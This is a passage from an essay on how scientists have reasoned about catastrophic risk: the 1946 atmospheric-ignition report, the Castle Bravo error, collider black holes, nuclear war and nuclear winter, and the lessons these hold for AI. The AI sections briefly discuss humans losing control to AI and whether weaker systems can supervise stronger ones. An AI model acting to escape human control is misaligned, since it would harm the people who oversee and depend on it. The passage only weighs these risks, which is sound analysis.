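where v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, Q is the energy that one fusion releases, and σ is the *cross-section*, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another for the purpose of fusing. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds present at a given temperature. Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen. Konopinski and his colleagues therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were uncertain. They set σ at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), about the full geometrical size of the nuclei, as though every collision that overcame the repulsion led to fusion. For Q they used 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei become magnesium and an alpha particle,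 which is a fast helium nucleus. They also assumed at first that all this energy stayed where the reaction released it.

The air loses energy through its electrons, which have come loose from their atoms at this temperature. Collisions with nuclei heat the electrons, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays, a process called *bremsstrahlung*. These X-rays are energetic enough to pass through cold air, so they carry energy out of the burning region. To calculate the loss, the three physicists looked for the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. The gain and the loss per nucleus are both proportional to the density of the air, so their ratio depends only on temperature.

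This result is the *safety factor*, the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If it is above 1, the fire goes out. Yiu reports that it is about a thousand at 11 billion degrees. It falls as the temperature rises, because fusion at first speeds up much faster than radiation does. The three men called this fall the one disquieting feature of their results. The lowest value they found was about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees.

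The factor of 1.6 is a worst-case figure, calculated from assumptions chosen to make it as small as possible. Later measurements suggest that the true cross-section is at most about one barn, which by itself would double the factor to more than 3. A fire would also lose more energy as it grew, because X-rays crossing the hot air on their way out strike electrons and on average take energy from them.

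A bomb would also have to heat enough air to start the reaction. Alpha particles carry much of the energy, and in air that hot they travel about 57 metres before giving it up. In a smaller ball of hot air, they would escape into the cold air outside. A ball with a 57-metre radius holds about 776,000 cubic metres of air, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so together they need about 9 × 10¹⁹ joules. That equals 22,000 megatons of TNT, over a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, and the electrons would need additional energy. Bernstein (2009) calculates in *What You Always Wanted To Know About Nuclear Weapons* that a kilogram of uranium yields at most about 19,000 tons of TNT, so the bomb would have to split nearly 1,200 tonnes of it. That assumes all the energy goes into the air in the right form, but Konopinski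 and his colleagues thought that a fission bomb would deliver 1% at best.

Larger bombs reduced this margin. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb, which brings the factor of a million down to about 440. If the nitrogen became carbon and oxygen instead, the heavier fragments would stop sooner, so a ball with a radius of 7 metres might be enough, and heating it would take only about 40 megatons. But this reaction releases less energy, which raises the safety factor to about 2.7, and no real bomb could put all its energy into so little air. Bethe (1946) had explained in the *Bulletin* that a bomb must also heat its own casing and machinery, so the air around the bombs of the time reached only about a million degrees. The Soviet bomb weighed more than ten times as much as the air in the smaller ball. The radiation argument is still more reassuring, because it holds at every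 temperature and so does not depend on the size of the bomb.

Bethe had supporting evidence from the stars. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, much hotter than air near a bomb, and stars contain plenty of nitrogen and oxygen. If these elements could burn explosively at such temperatures, stars would already have used them up. Even the reaction between hydrogen and carbon, one of the most likely in a star, takes millions of years, which he estimated was 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. He admitted this evidence had a weakness, because astronomers had to infer the temperatures inside stars from theory.

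The 1946 report ends less confidently than its figures might suggest. It could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and it concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

In experiments in the 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory used an accelerator it had built to fire nitrogen nuclei at one another and measured how often they fused. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who did the work, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the measurements were needed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore examined what it would take for a nuclear explosion to start self-sustaining fusion in the air or the oceans. They ruled it out entirely for the air.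 The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they have, and it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction.

The atomic bomb, which physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere, is the clearest case so far of a technology that might have led to ruin, and caution did not stop it. Caution required a check that took a few physicists a small part of their time. Critics who say that fear of ruin would have prevented every advance have to explain why it did not prevent this one. The case is also difficult for defenders of caution, because the project continued during the check and the best measurements came only after the bombs.

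### An error at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives the yield its designers expected as about 5 megatons, while other accounts give 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and released tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and lithium-7 supplied more energy than lithium-6. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 80 miles away. Bernstein writes that all 23 of the crew had radiation sickness by the time they reached port, and that the radio operator later died.

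Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the Bravo mistake to question the earlier ignition calculation. The designers had worked on the Bravo calculation for longer than anyone had worked on ignition, and by 1954 they knew more about fusion, yet they were badly wrong. He argues that the chance of a serious error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was. He also criticizes the wartime work because secrecy ruled out outside review and the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He would have set up a second team to do the analysis independently, and another to make the best case against going ahead.

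These criticisms are fair, but the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield and could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues were looking for an upper limit. The Bravo designers wrongly treated a nucleus as inert. In the ignition report, Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei caused fusion. An error would have overturned their conclusion only if it had understated the danger by more than the margin. This made it less likely that a mistake would matter, but it did not protect against a process that nobody had thought of.

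### When the argument itself may be wrong

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had raised this worry in March 1946, when the Navy was planning to explode a bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what may happen when people push far into new territory. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave the worry a mathematical form in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

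P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report normally gives the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. The public wants to know the overall chance, which includes the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such report in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that when there is a flaw the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total. Recalculating the report's figure as one in a trillion would barely change the total.

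If the calculations were sound, the chance of ignition, P(X|A), was zero, which is what Bethe meant by "impossible". But suppose that in 1945 there was a 1% chance of a serious error, and that an error would have left a one in a thousand chance of burning the atmosphere. The total chance of ignition is then one in 100,000, about three times Compton's supposed limit. So Compton could have been right to want a probability even if Bethe was right that physics gave none. Both inputs are guesses, however. If an error would have left only a one in a million chance, the total falls to one in 100 million.

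The formula is easy to misapply, because any safety argument could contain a mistake. A flaw in the argument that electric wiring is safe would lead to house fires, not ruin, so P(X|not A) remains tiny. The formula is alarming only when there is some reason, such as Teller's question about nitrogen, to suspect danger before considering the safety argument.

A second argument also reduces the risk. If two safety arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. Bethe's evidence from the stars provided only part of this benefit, because he used similar nuclear theory to interpret the stars and to analyse the bomb. Measurements like those at Oak Ridge are more useful because they can expose a mistake that several theorists share.

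### Cosmic rays and colliders

Particle colliders raised the same problem in a field where theory was less complete. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared that it would make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, the main fear was that it would make a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and grow.

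Physicists had theoretical reasons to think that neither would happen, but a collider exists to explore conditions where theories may fail. They therefore also looked to cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. When a cosmic-ray proton of energy E strikes a proton of mass m at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about √(2Emc²), where c is the speed of light. To match the Geneva machine's design energy of 14 trillion electron volts, E must be about 10¹⁷ electron volts, and many cosmic rays have more than this. In 2008 a group of physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the machine, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 of its experimental programmes on the Earth alone.

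This argument needs no theory of what the collisions produce, but its simplest form does not account for how fast the products move. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so whatever it makes keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes of the kind that could threaten the Earth. Astronomers see very old stars of both kinds, so either cosmic rays do not make such black holes or the black holes grow too slowly to matter. Because the evidence comes from other stars, it would hold even if there were an anthropic shadow.

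The gap in the simple version shows why Ord and his co-authors wanted to allow for flaws in the argument. A reader who accepted the simple version in 1999 would have reached the right conclusion for an incomplete reason. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of catastrophe at the Brookhaven collider was at most one in 50 million, and regarded this limit as reassuring. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, which no laboratory would accept from an ordinary accident. The true risk may have been far below the limit, but no one could tell that from the limit alone.

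### Whether AI has a comparable calculation

Nobody has produced a calculation like this for AI. Ignition suited one unusually well because there was only one route to ruin, a reaction spreading through air or water, and it required the energy gained to exceed the energy lost. Physicists could set an upper limit on the gain because a nitrogen nucleus has a known size and a limited amount of energy to release. People who fear AI describe several routes to ruin, including engineered diseases and a gradual loss of human control, and they have not found a quantity that would have to pass a known threshold in every case. There is also no agreed theory of what a given AI system will be able to do.

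Physics limits computers, but too loosely to rule out dangerous AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Computers may use energy much less efficiently than brains do, so this comparison doesn't show how intelligent the data centre's programs are. But it does mean that we can't rely on a shortage of energy to keep them less capable than people. AI also lacks a reassuring natural experiment like the one cosmic rays provided. The closest case is the evolution of human beings, and many other large animals fared badly as a result of it.

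The lack of a calculated upper limit on the harm AI could do is not evidence that AI is dangerous. It also doesn't set AI apart from earlier technologies, since nobody could have calculated such a limit for the printing press. But it does change the effect of demanding proof of safety. At Los Alamos, a few good physicists could meet that demand. If no comparable proof is possible for AI, the same demand amounts to a permanent ban.

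Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, tried to revive Compton's approach in 2025. He called on AI companies to calculate the *Compton constant*, his name for the probability that a race to build highly capable AI ends with people losing control of the Earth. His own estimate, in a paper with three students, was above 90%. Asking companies for a figure and their reasoning is sensible, because others can then criticize both. But the name implies firmer knowledge than anyone has. The bomb physicists relied on an energy balance, whereas Tegmark's estimate depends on a model of how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones.

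The formula for flawed arguments applies to alarming estimates as much as to reassuring ones. Suppose an argument puts the chance of losing control at 90%, but the argument has only a 30% chance of being sound, and the chance of losing control is 5% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 30%. Doubt about an argument moves an extreme estimate back towards what a person would have believed without it. It therefore lowers Tegmark's figure, and raises the estimated risk where an argument claims that AI could not possibly cause ruin.

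In August 2026, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a comment on the petition "Pacing the Frontier" that the Manhattan Project had gone ahead with the Trinity test despite thinking it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere. He feared that rivalry with China would push AI developers into similar risks. A critic replied that Zhao had the history wrong, because the physicists had ruled out the danger with blackboard calculations before the test, and that the probability was zero.

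The critic is closer to the truth about the Trinity test. The worry was that nitrogen in the air would burn, and by July 1945 the physicists who had studied this did not expect it to happen. But the critic relies heavily on the 1946 report, which nobody had at the time of the test, and the probability was zero only if the argument was sound. The meeting by the lake would have been a better example for Zhao. There, Compton and Oppenheimer chose to keep building the bomb while the question was still open, because they were afraid that Germany would build one first. If Teller had been right, a German test would have been just as deadly as an American one, so winning the race would not have removed the danger.

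Physics could show whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but it could not predict how governments would use the weapon. Bethe ended his 1946 article by telling readers who still worried about ignition that there was an "immeasurably greater danger" of a war fought with atomic weapons.

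## Nuclear weapons, a fear that was partly borne out

Much of what physicists predicted about the bomb has happened, though not the war that Bethe feared. Their alarm resembles alarm about AI more closely than the old fears of coffee and electric light do, because the physicists feared for whole nations and could explain how the destruction would happen.

### From Szilard to the Franck Report

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could split an atom and release two more, and each of those did the same, the number of split atoms would double at every step. In uranium, which turned out to be suitable, eighty doublings would split about a kilogram, enough to destroy a city. Szilard saw the military use and kept the idea secret.

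Ord recounts that the secret did not last once fission was discovered. Otto Hahn found in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and Szilard wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to say nothing about chain reactions. A bad cold delayed him, and within about a week Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each seen the possibility themselves. Joliot-Curie's team published in the spring of 1939, and by the end of April the German war office was starting a secret project. Szilard then helped persuade President Roosevelt to start an American one because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

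By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard was trying to stop the United States from dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. He and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, made their case in a secret report that the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) calls "a classic of the nuclear age". *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) described nuclear power as "fraught with infinitely greater dangers than were all the inventions of the past". The group expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight or ten to draw even.

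The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. The Franck Report had also explained that neither secrecy nor a monopoly on uranium ore would prevent this, because the basic physics was common knowledge and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had ore of its own.

They were less accurate about the weapons. They thought that within ten years a bomb weighing under a ton might destroy more than ten square miles of a city. They had estimated three square miles for 20,000 tons of TNT. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the yield, so their estimate implies about 250 square miles for the 15 megatons of Castle Bravo, nine years later, though that bomb weighed more than ten tons. They also believed that a country whose cities had been destroyed would struggle to strike back, and they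 suggested scattering American industry and city dwellers across the countryside. Missile-carrying submarines later made retaliation much more certain, and the United States did not disperse its cities.

People can correctly predict that a technology will be more dangerous than all earlier ones. Five weeks before the first nuclear test, Franck's committee identified what made the bomb more dangerous, an explosive power against which science could offer no adequate protection. The committee's report is weaker as a forecast of ruin because, although it contains the phrase "total mutual destruction", the committee thought that Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack.

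Scientists at Los Alamos asked whether enough bombs could poison the whole planet. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Frederick Reines (1947) calculated the dose that people on the ground would receive if the radioactive products of many Nagasaki-type bombs spread evenly around the globe. He found that if all the material settled on the surface, it would take several hundred thousand bombs to give everyone a lethal dose, which he took to be about 500 roentgens. He warned that the weather would make the real doses very uneven. The number was reassuring when the United States had about a dozen bombs, but less so a few years later, when a single hydrogen bomb could have several hundred times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb.

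In 1945, scientists at Los Alamos made a far more alarming estimate. According to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take...*, they thought that "in the neighborhood of 10 to 100 Supers" could put the human race in peril. The Super was a hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. Governments later exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons in the open air, with a total yield of about 440 megatons. The fallout probably caused many thousands of cancers but did not endanger the species. The lower end of the range was therefore wrong, unless the Supers were meant to be much larger than most of the hydrogen bombs that followed.

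### Which predictions came true

Within two months of the Franck Report, two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The arms race followed, and the weapons spread to other states. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a regularly updated page by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. At the start of 2026, nine countries had about 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantlement. About 2,100 were ready for use at short notice.

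Other predictions failed. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki, and no civilization has collapsed because of them.

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, mostly in the 1990s, but it is now a misleading measure of the danger. It is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow and Ban Treaty Gains Ground* (2026). SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

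New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball complains that President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the two sides sought a replacement. On 19 November the two presidents met President Xi in Shenzhen. The three declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limiting arsenals in their statement. Some older safeguards remain. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* mentions the centres that the United States and Russia staff around the clock, which American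 officials used on 11 September 2001 to reassure Russia that American forces were not preparing to attack it. China has barely any such arrangements with the United States.

Critics of caution usually include nuclear power in their lists of technologies that people feared too much, and leave out nuclear weapons. They object that the same caution would have stopped earlier technologies, but that objection only works for technologies that were plainly worth building, and people disagree about whether the bomb was. Its defenders say that it shortened the war with Japan and has since deterred great powers from fighting one another. Several of the people who built it thought the world would have been safer without it. An argument for caution may be mistaken, but showing that it would have stopped the bomb is not enough to refute it.

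### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air inside was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, calmed him down, and B-59 surfaced.

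Orlov told the story decades later, and other Soviet officers doubted parts of it. In Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it. In both versions, whether to fire the torpedo depended on the judgment of a few exhausted men. Firing it would not automatically have meant general war, but Kennedy would have had to choose a response after losing ships to a nuclear weapon.

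In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for the radar, but they would have had only minutes to decide, and relations with Washington were very bad that autumn.

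### From burning cities to failed harvests

In the early 1980s scientists began to fear the smoke from a nuclear war as well as the radiation. The flash of a nuclear explosion over a city can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast breaks buildings open and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years. Because it is black, it absorbs sunlight, warms the surrounding air and rises further. In the resulting *nuclear winter*, less light reaches the ground, the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, rainfall declines, and crops fail even in countries far from the war.

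The amount of soot in the stratosphere is a product of several uncertain numbers:

soot = bombs × area burned by each × fuel burned per unit of area × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough.

A hundred bombs might each burn 13 square kilometres, roughly the area that burned at Hiroshima. If 100 kilograms of material burns on each square metre and 2% of it becomes soot, about 2 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere if 80% rises that far, but only 130,000 tonnes if 5% does. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that whether the world cools noticeably can depend on one disputed number.

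The best-known famine estimates come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and her colleagues. They fed several amounts of soot into a climate model and used the results to model crops and fisheries. A war between India and Pakistan that used 100 small weapons and produced 5 million tonnes of soot would leave about 255 million people without food two years later. A larger war between them that produced 47 million tonnes would leave about 2.5 billion without food, and a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would leave more than 5 billion. These figures assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible in such a crisis but would make the famine worse.

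Most critics accept that this much soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they doubt that it would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that well under a million tonnes reached the stratosphere. Alan Robock and other defenders of nuclear winter replied that Reisner's team had modelled a thinly built American suburb, with too little fuel to make a firestorm. Real fires give some support to each side. Smoke from the Kuwaiti oil wells that Iraqi troops set alight in 1991 stayed lower than the astronomer Carl Sagan had feared. But smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 entered the stratosphere and rose for weeks as the sun heated it.

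Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that the two sides divide largely by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross thinks institutional interest helps explain the laboratories' position. It may, but opponents of nuclear weapons also have a reason to prefer a prediction of severe cooling, and neither motive is evidence of how high the smoke would rise. Edward Teller, who had first raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, was prominent among the doubters in the 1980s. He argued that nobody could know whether nuclear war would cool the Earth.

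The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, was similarly cautious. It included no new modeling and did not consider radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next and is relatively large for the fires and for how people would respond. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today, and some had assumed that countries would use all their weapons, when about half was more likely. The review proposed four standard scenarios, from a single explosion to 2,000 warheads, and asked research groups to compare their models systematically. It did not estimate how many people would die in any of the scenarios. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

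None of these famine estimates amounts to extinction. If 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people died, 3 billion would be left, about as many as were alive in 1960, and in Xia's model Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves. Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapon Destructiveness*, a post on a military blog, claims that the vast majority of people would survive a nuclear war and that civilization would too. The first claim depends on the critics of nuclear winter being right. Nielsen thinks that the deaths, the cooling and the loss of infrastructure together would "at least plausibly threaten human extinction", but he does not explain what would kill the survivors in remote places with food. Permanent collapse is harder to rule out than extinction, because no industrial society has had to recover from losses on that scale.

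### What 81 years of survival show

After the bombing of Japan in 1945, the world went 81 years, to 2026, without another nuclear war. If the annual chance of such a war had been a constant p, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^81.

| Annual risk | Chance of no war in 81 years | Chance of a war in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99.4% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 5%, since it would be almost sixty times as likely if the risk were 0.1%. It is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Someone who initially thought the three rates equally probable should now give about 67% to the lowest, 32% to the middle one and 1% to the highest. The two lower rates both remain plausible, but a nuclear war in the next century would be likely at 1% and unlikely at 0.1%.

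The calculation treats every year alike, although 1962 was clearly more dangerous than 1995, and only one country had the bomb until 1949. The anthropic shadow is not a serious problem here, because a nuclear war would probably leave plenty of people to record it. Since the 81 years passed without a nuclear war, they give some information about how often such wars start but none about whether one would lead to ruin.

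Near misses can help estimate the risk of nuclear war where the bare record can't. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone accounts for an average risk of 0.4% to 0.6% a year over the whole period. If the true chance was one in a hundred, it accounts for about 0.01%. Optimists can point out that somebody stopped the danger each time, which suggests that the safeguards were better than they looked, but pessimists can answer that in 1962 those safeguards depended partly on Arkhipov's presence on one particular submarine. They disagree about how many further steps lay between each incident and a war, which historians can investigate.

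### "Easy nukes"

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from Szilard's discovery and imagines a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could release nuclear energy by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. People would soon have begun destroying cities. Governments could not have banned glass, metal and batteries, so they would have had to watch everybody closely or accept the loss of their cities.

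The hard part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in the Hiroshima bomb, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating the two is slow and expensive. Separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to Ord, and at its peak the project employed one in every thousand Americans. By comparison, the uranium bomb was easy to design. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that at least two people later worked out plausible homemade designs, but nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because they could not get the material.

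This bottleneck made control feasible. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and reactors, which are large and costly, but they could never search every garage. Nobody could have known before 1939 that the bottleneck would exist, and it would have existed even if Szilard had been careless. Governments still had to negotiate treaties and pay for inspections, and they nearly chose to control uranium ore, which was the wrong target. By the end of the war the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but low-grade ore is too common for a monopoly to last. Franck and colleagues had seen the weakness of an American monopoly, though they thought an international authority might ration ore if countries trusted one another. The bottleneck has since widened, because small teams built centrifuges that separate uranium about fifty times as efficiently as the wartime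 methods.

Bostrom's example has a weakness. If a current through metal could set off a nuclear explosion, lightning or ordinary accidents would probably have done so long before 1933. Bethe argued similarly that stars would already have burned any fuel that could explode at their temperatures. But this objection applies only to dangers that could easily arise naturally or by chance, and a recipe might require a combination that would never occur without a designer. The thought experiment shows that humanity survived nuclear physics partly through good luck about the material, but not how likely the next discovery is to lack a similar bottleneck.

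### Nuclear weapons as a model for AI

Training the most capable AI systems takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. People who want international control see these chips as a possible counterpart to enriched uranium. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed that superintelligence might eventually require something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Marc Andreessen rejected the comparison in an essay that year, writing that AI, unlike plutonium, consists of math and code, the easiest materials in the world to get. That is true of the finished program but not of the machines that train it. Still, restricting chips would limit AI less than restricting uranium limits bombs, because chips have countless ordinary uses and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given result. Better designs have also reduced the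 material needed for a bomb, but physics sets a minimum there, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for a dangerous AI.

The two technologies differ most in how easily they can be copied. Each new warhead needs its own plutonium or uranium, so stealing a design saves time but doesn't provide a bomb. A trained AI system is a file, and a thief who copies it has the whole system, although running it at scale still takes chips. Adapting a freely available model for harm can also take far less money than turning a power reactor into an arsenal. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made such a model much more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent.

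Secrecy has a poor record in both fields. Szilard kept his idea secret for about five years, until the discovery of fission made it obvious to others, and the Franck committee thought that wartime secrets would last only a few years more. AI researchers published many of their basic methods openly, and several companies release complete systems for anyone to download. If the nuclear case is a guide, controls on knowledge will slow its spread for a while, but lasting control will require something physical to inspect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI to a few trusted parties would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, and that societies should instead focus on withstanding misuse.

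Ord defends a modest use of the comparison. Five major powers tried to build the bomb during the Second World War, so historians can see which obstacles stopped some of them and not others. He treats this history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". He notes that the new technologies differ from the bomb in that they are not weapons and companies may lead their development. In 2022 he also hoped that the absence of total war would prevent an arms race, but that hope looks weaker now that some people inside AI companies fear a race with China.

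Formally, only a few heads of government can decide to use nuclear weapons, though in 1962 a submarine captain nearly made that decision. With AI, company executives decide what to build and release, and millions of customers decide what to do with it. The incentives also differ. Nobody earns money by exploding a warhead, so a state gives up little by leaving it in its silo, but a company earns nothing from an AI system that goes unused.

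Some strategists still hope that deterrence could work for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival states could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project about to gain a decisive lead. Nuclear deterrence was easier because both sides had seen Hiroshima and so agreed on what the weapon would do. A government that expects advanced AI to be safe and profitable may see a threat to sabotage its data centres as an attack on its economy. Its rival would also have to judge how close the project was to a decisive lead, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

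## Engineered organisms that reproduce

A living organism can keep multiplying after it escapes. This is *self-propagation*, the ability to make working copies without further human help. Two tonnes of leaked poison do roughly twice the harm of one, and a nuclear arsenal grows only as fast as people build warheads. With a self-propagating organism, the amount released may hardly matter, and nobody may be able to get it back. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff made this objection to recombinant DNA in a 1976 letter to *Science*, warning that "you cannot recall a new form of life."

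### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread by the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If a release infects N people, they infect NR others, and the nth generation of cases after them numbers NR^n. With R = 2, a single case leads to about a million in the twentieth generation. With R = ½ each generation is half the size of the one before, and the total number of cases is

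N(1 + R + R² + …) = N/(1 − R),

which comes to 2N. So if R is below 1 the outbreak dies out, and the harm stays proportional to the release.

If R is above 1, the outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect. In the simplest model, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which does not depend on N. For R = 2, z is about 80%. A small release may die out by chance. If the number of people each case infects varies at random around an average of 2, a chain that starts from one person has about a 20% chance of dying out, but the chance that ten separate chains all die out is only about one in eight million. The amount released therefore affects whether an outbreak takes hold much more than how large it becomes.

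R also depends on what people do. A vaccine that protects more than 1 − 1/R of the population brings R below 1. Health workers eliminated smallpox this way, and the last natural case was in 1977. But smallpox lived only in humans, and vaccinating people cannot remove a microbe that also lives in soil or in hundreds of other species.

An organism can have an R far above 1 without causing ruin. Each measles case can infect more than ten people where nobody is immune, but most people who catch it recover. The myxoma virus that Australia released to control rabbits in 1950 initially killed more than 99% of those it infected. The rabbit population survived, and within a few years milder strains had largely taken over, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to infect others. To cause human extinction, an organism would have to spread almost everywhere, kill almost everyone it infected,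 and keep doing so as people became scarce.

### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

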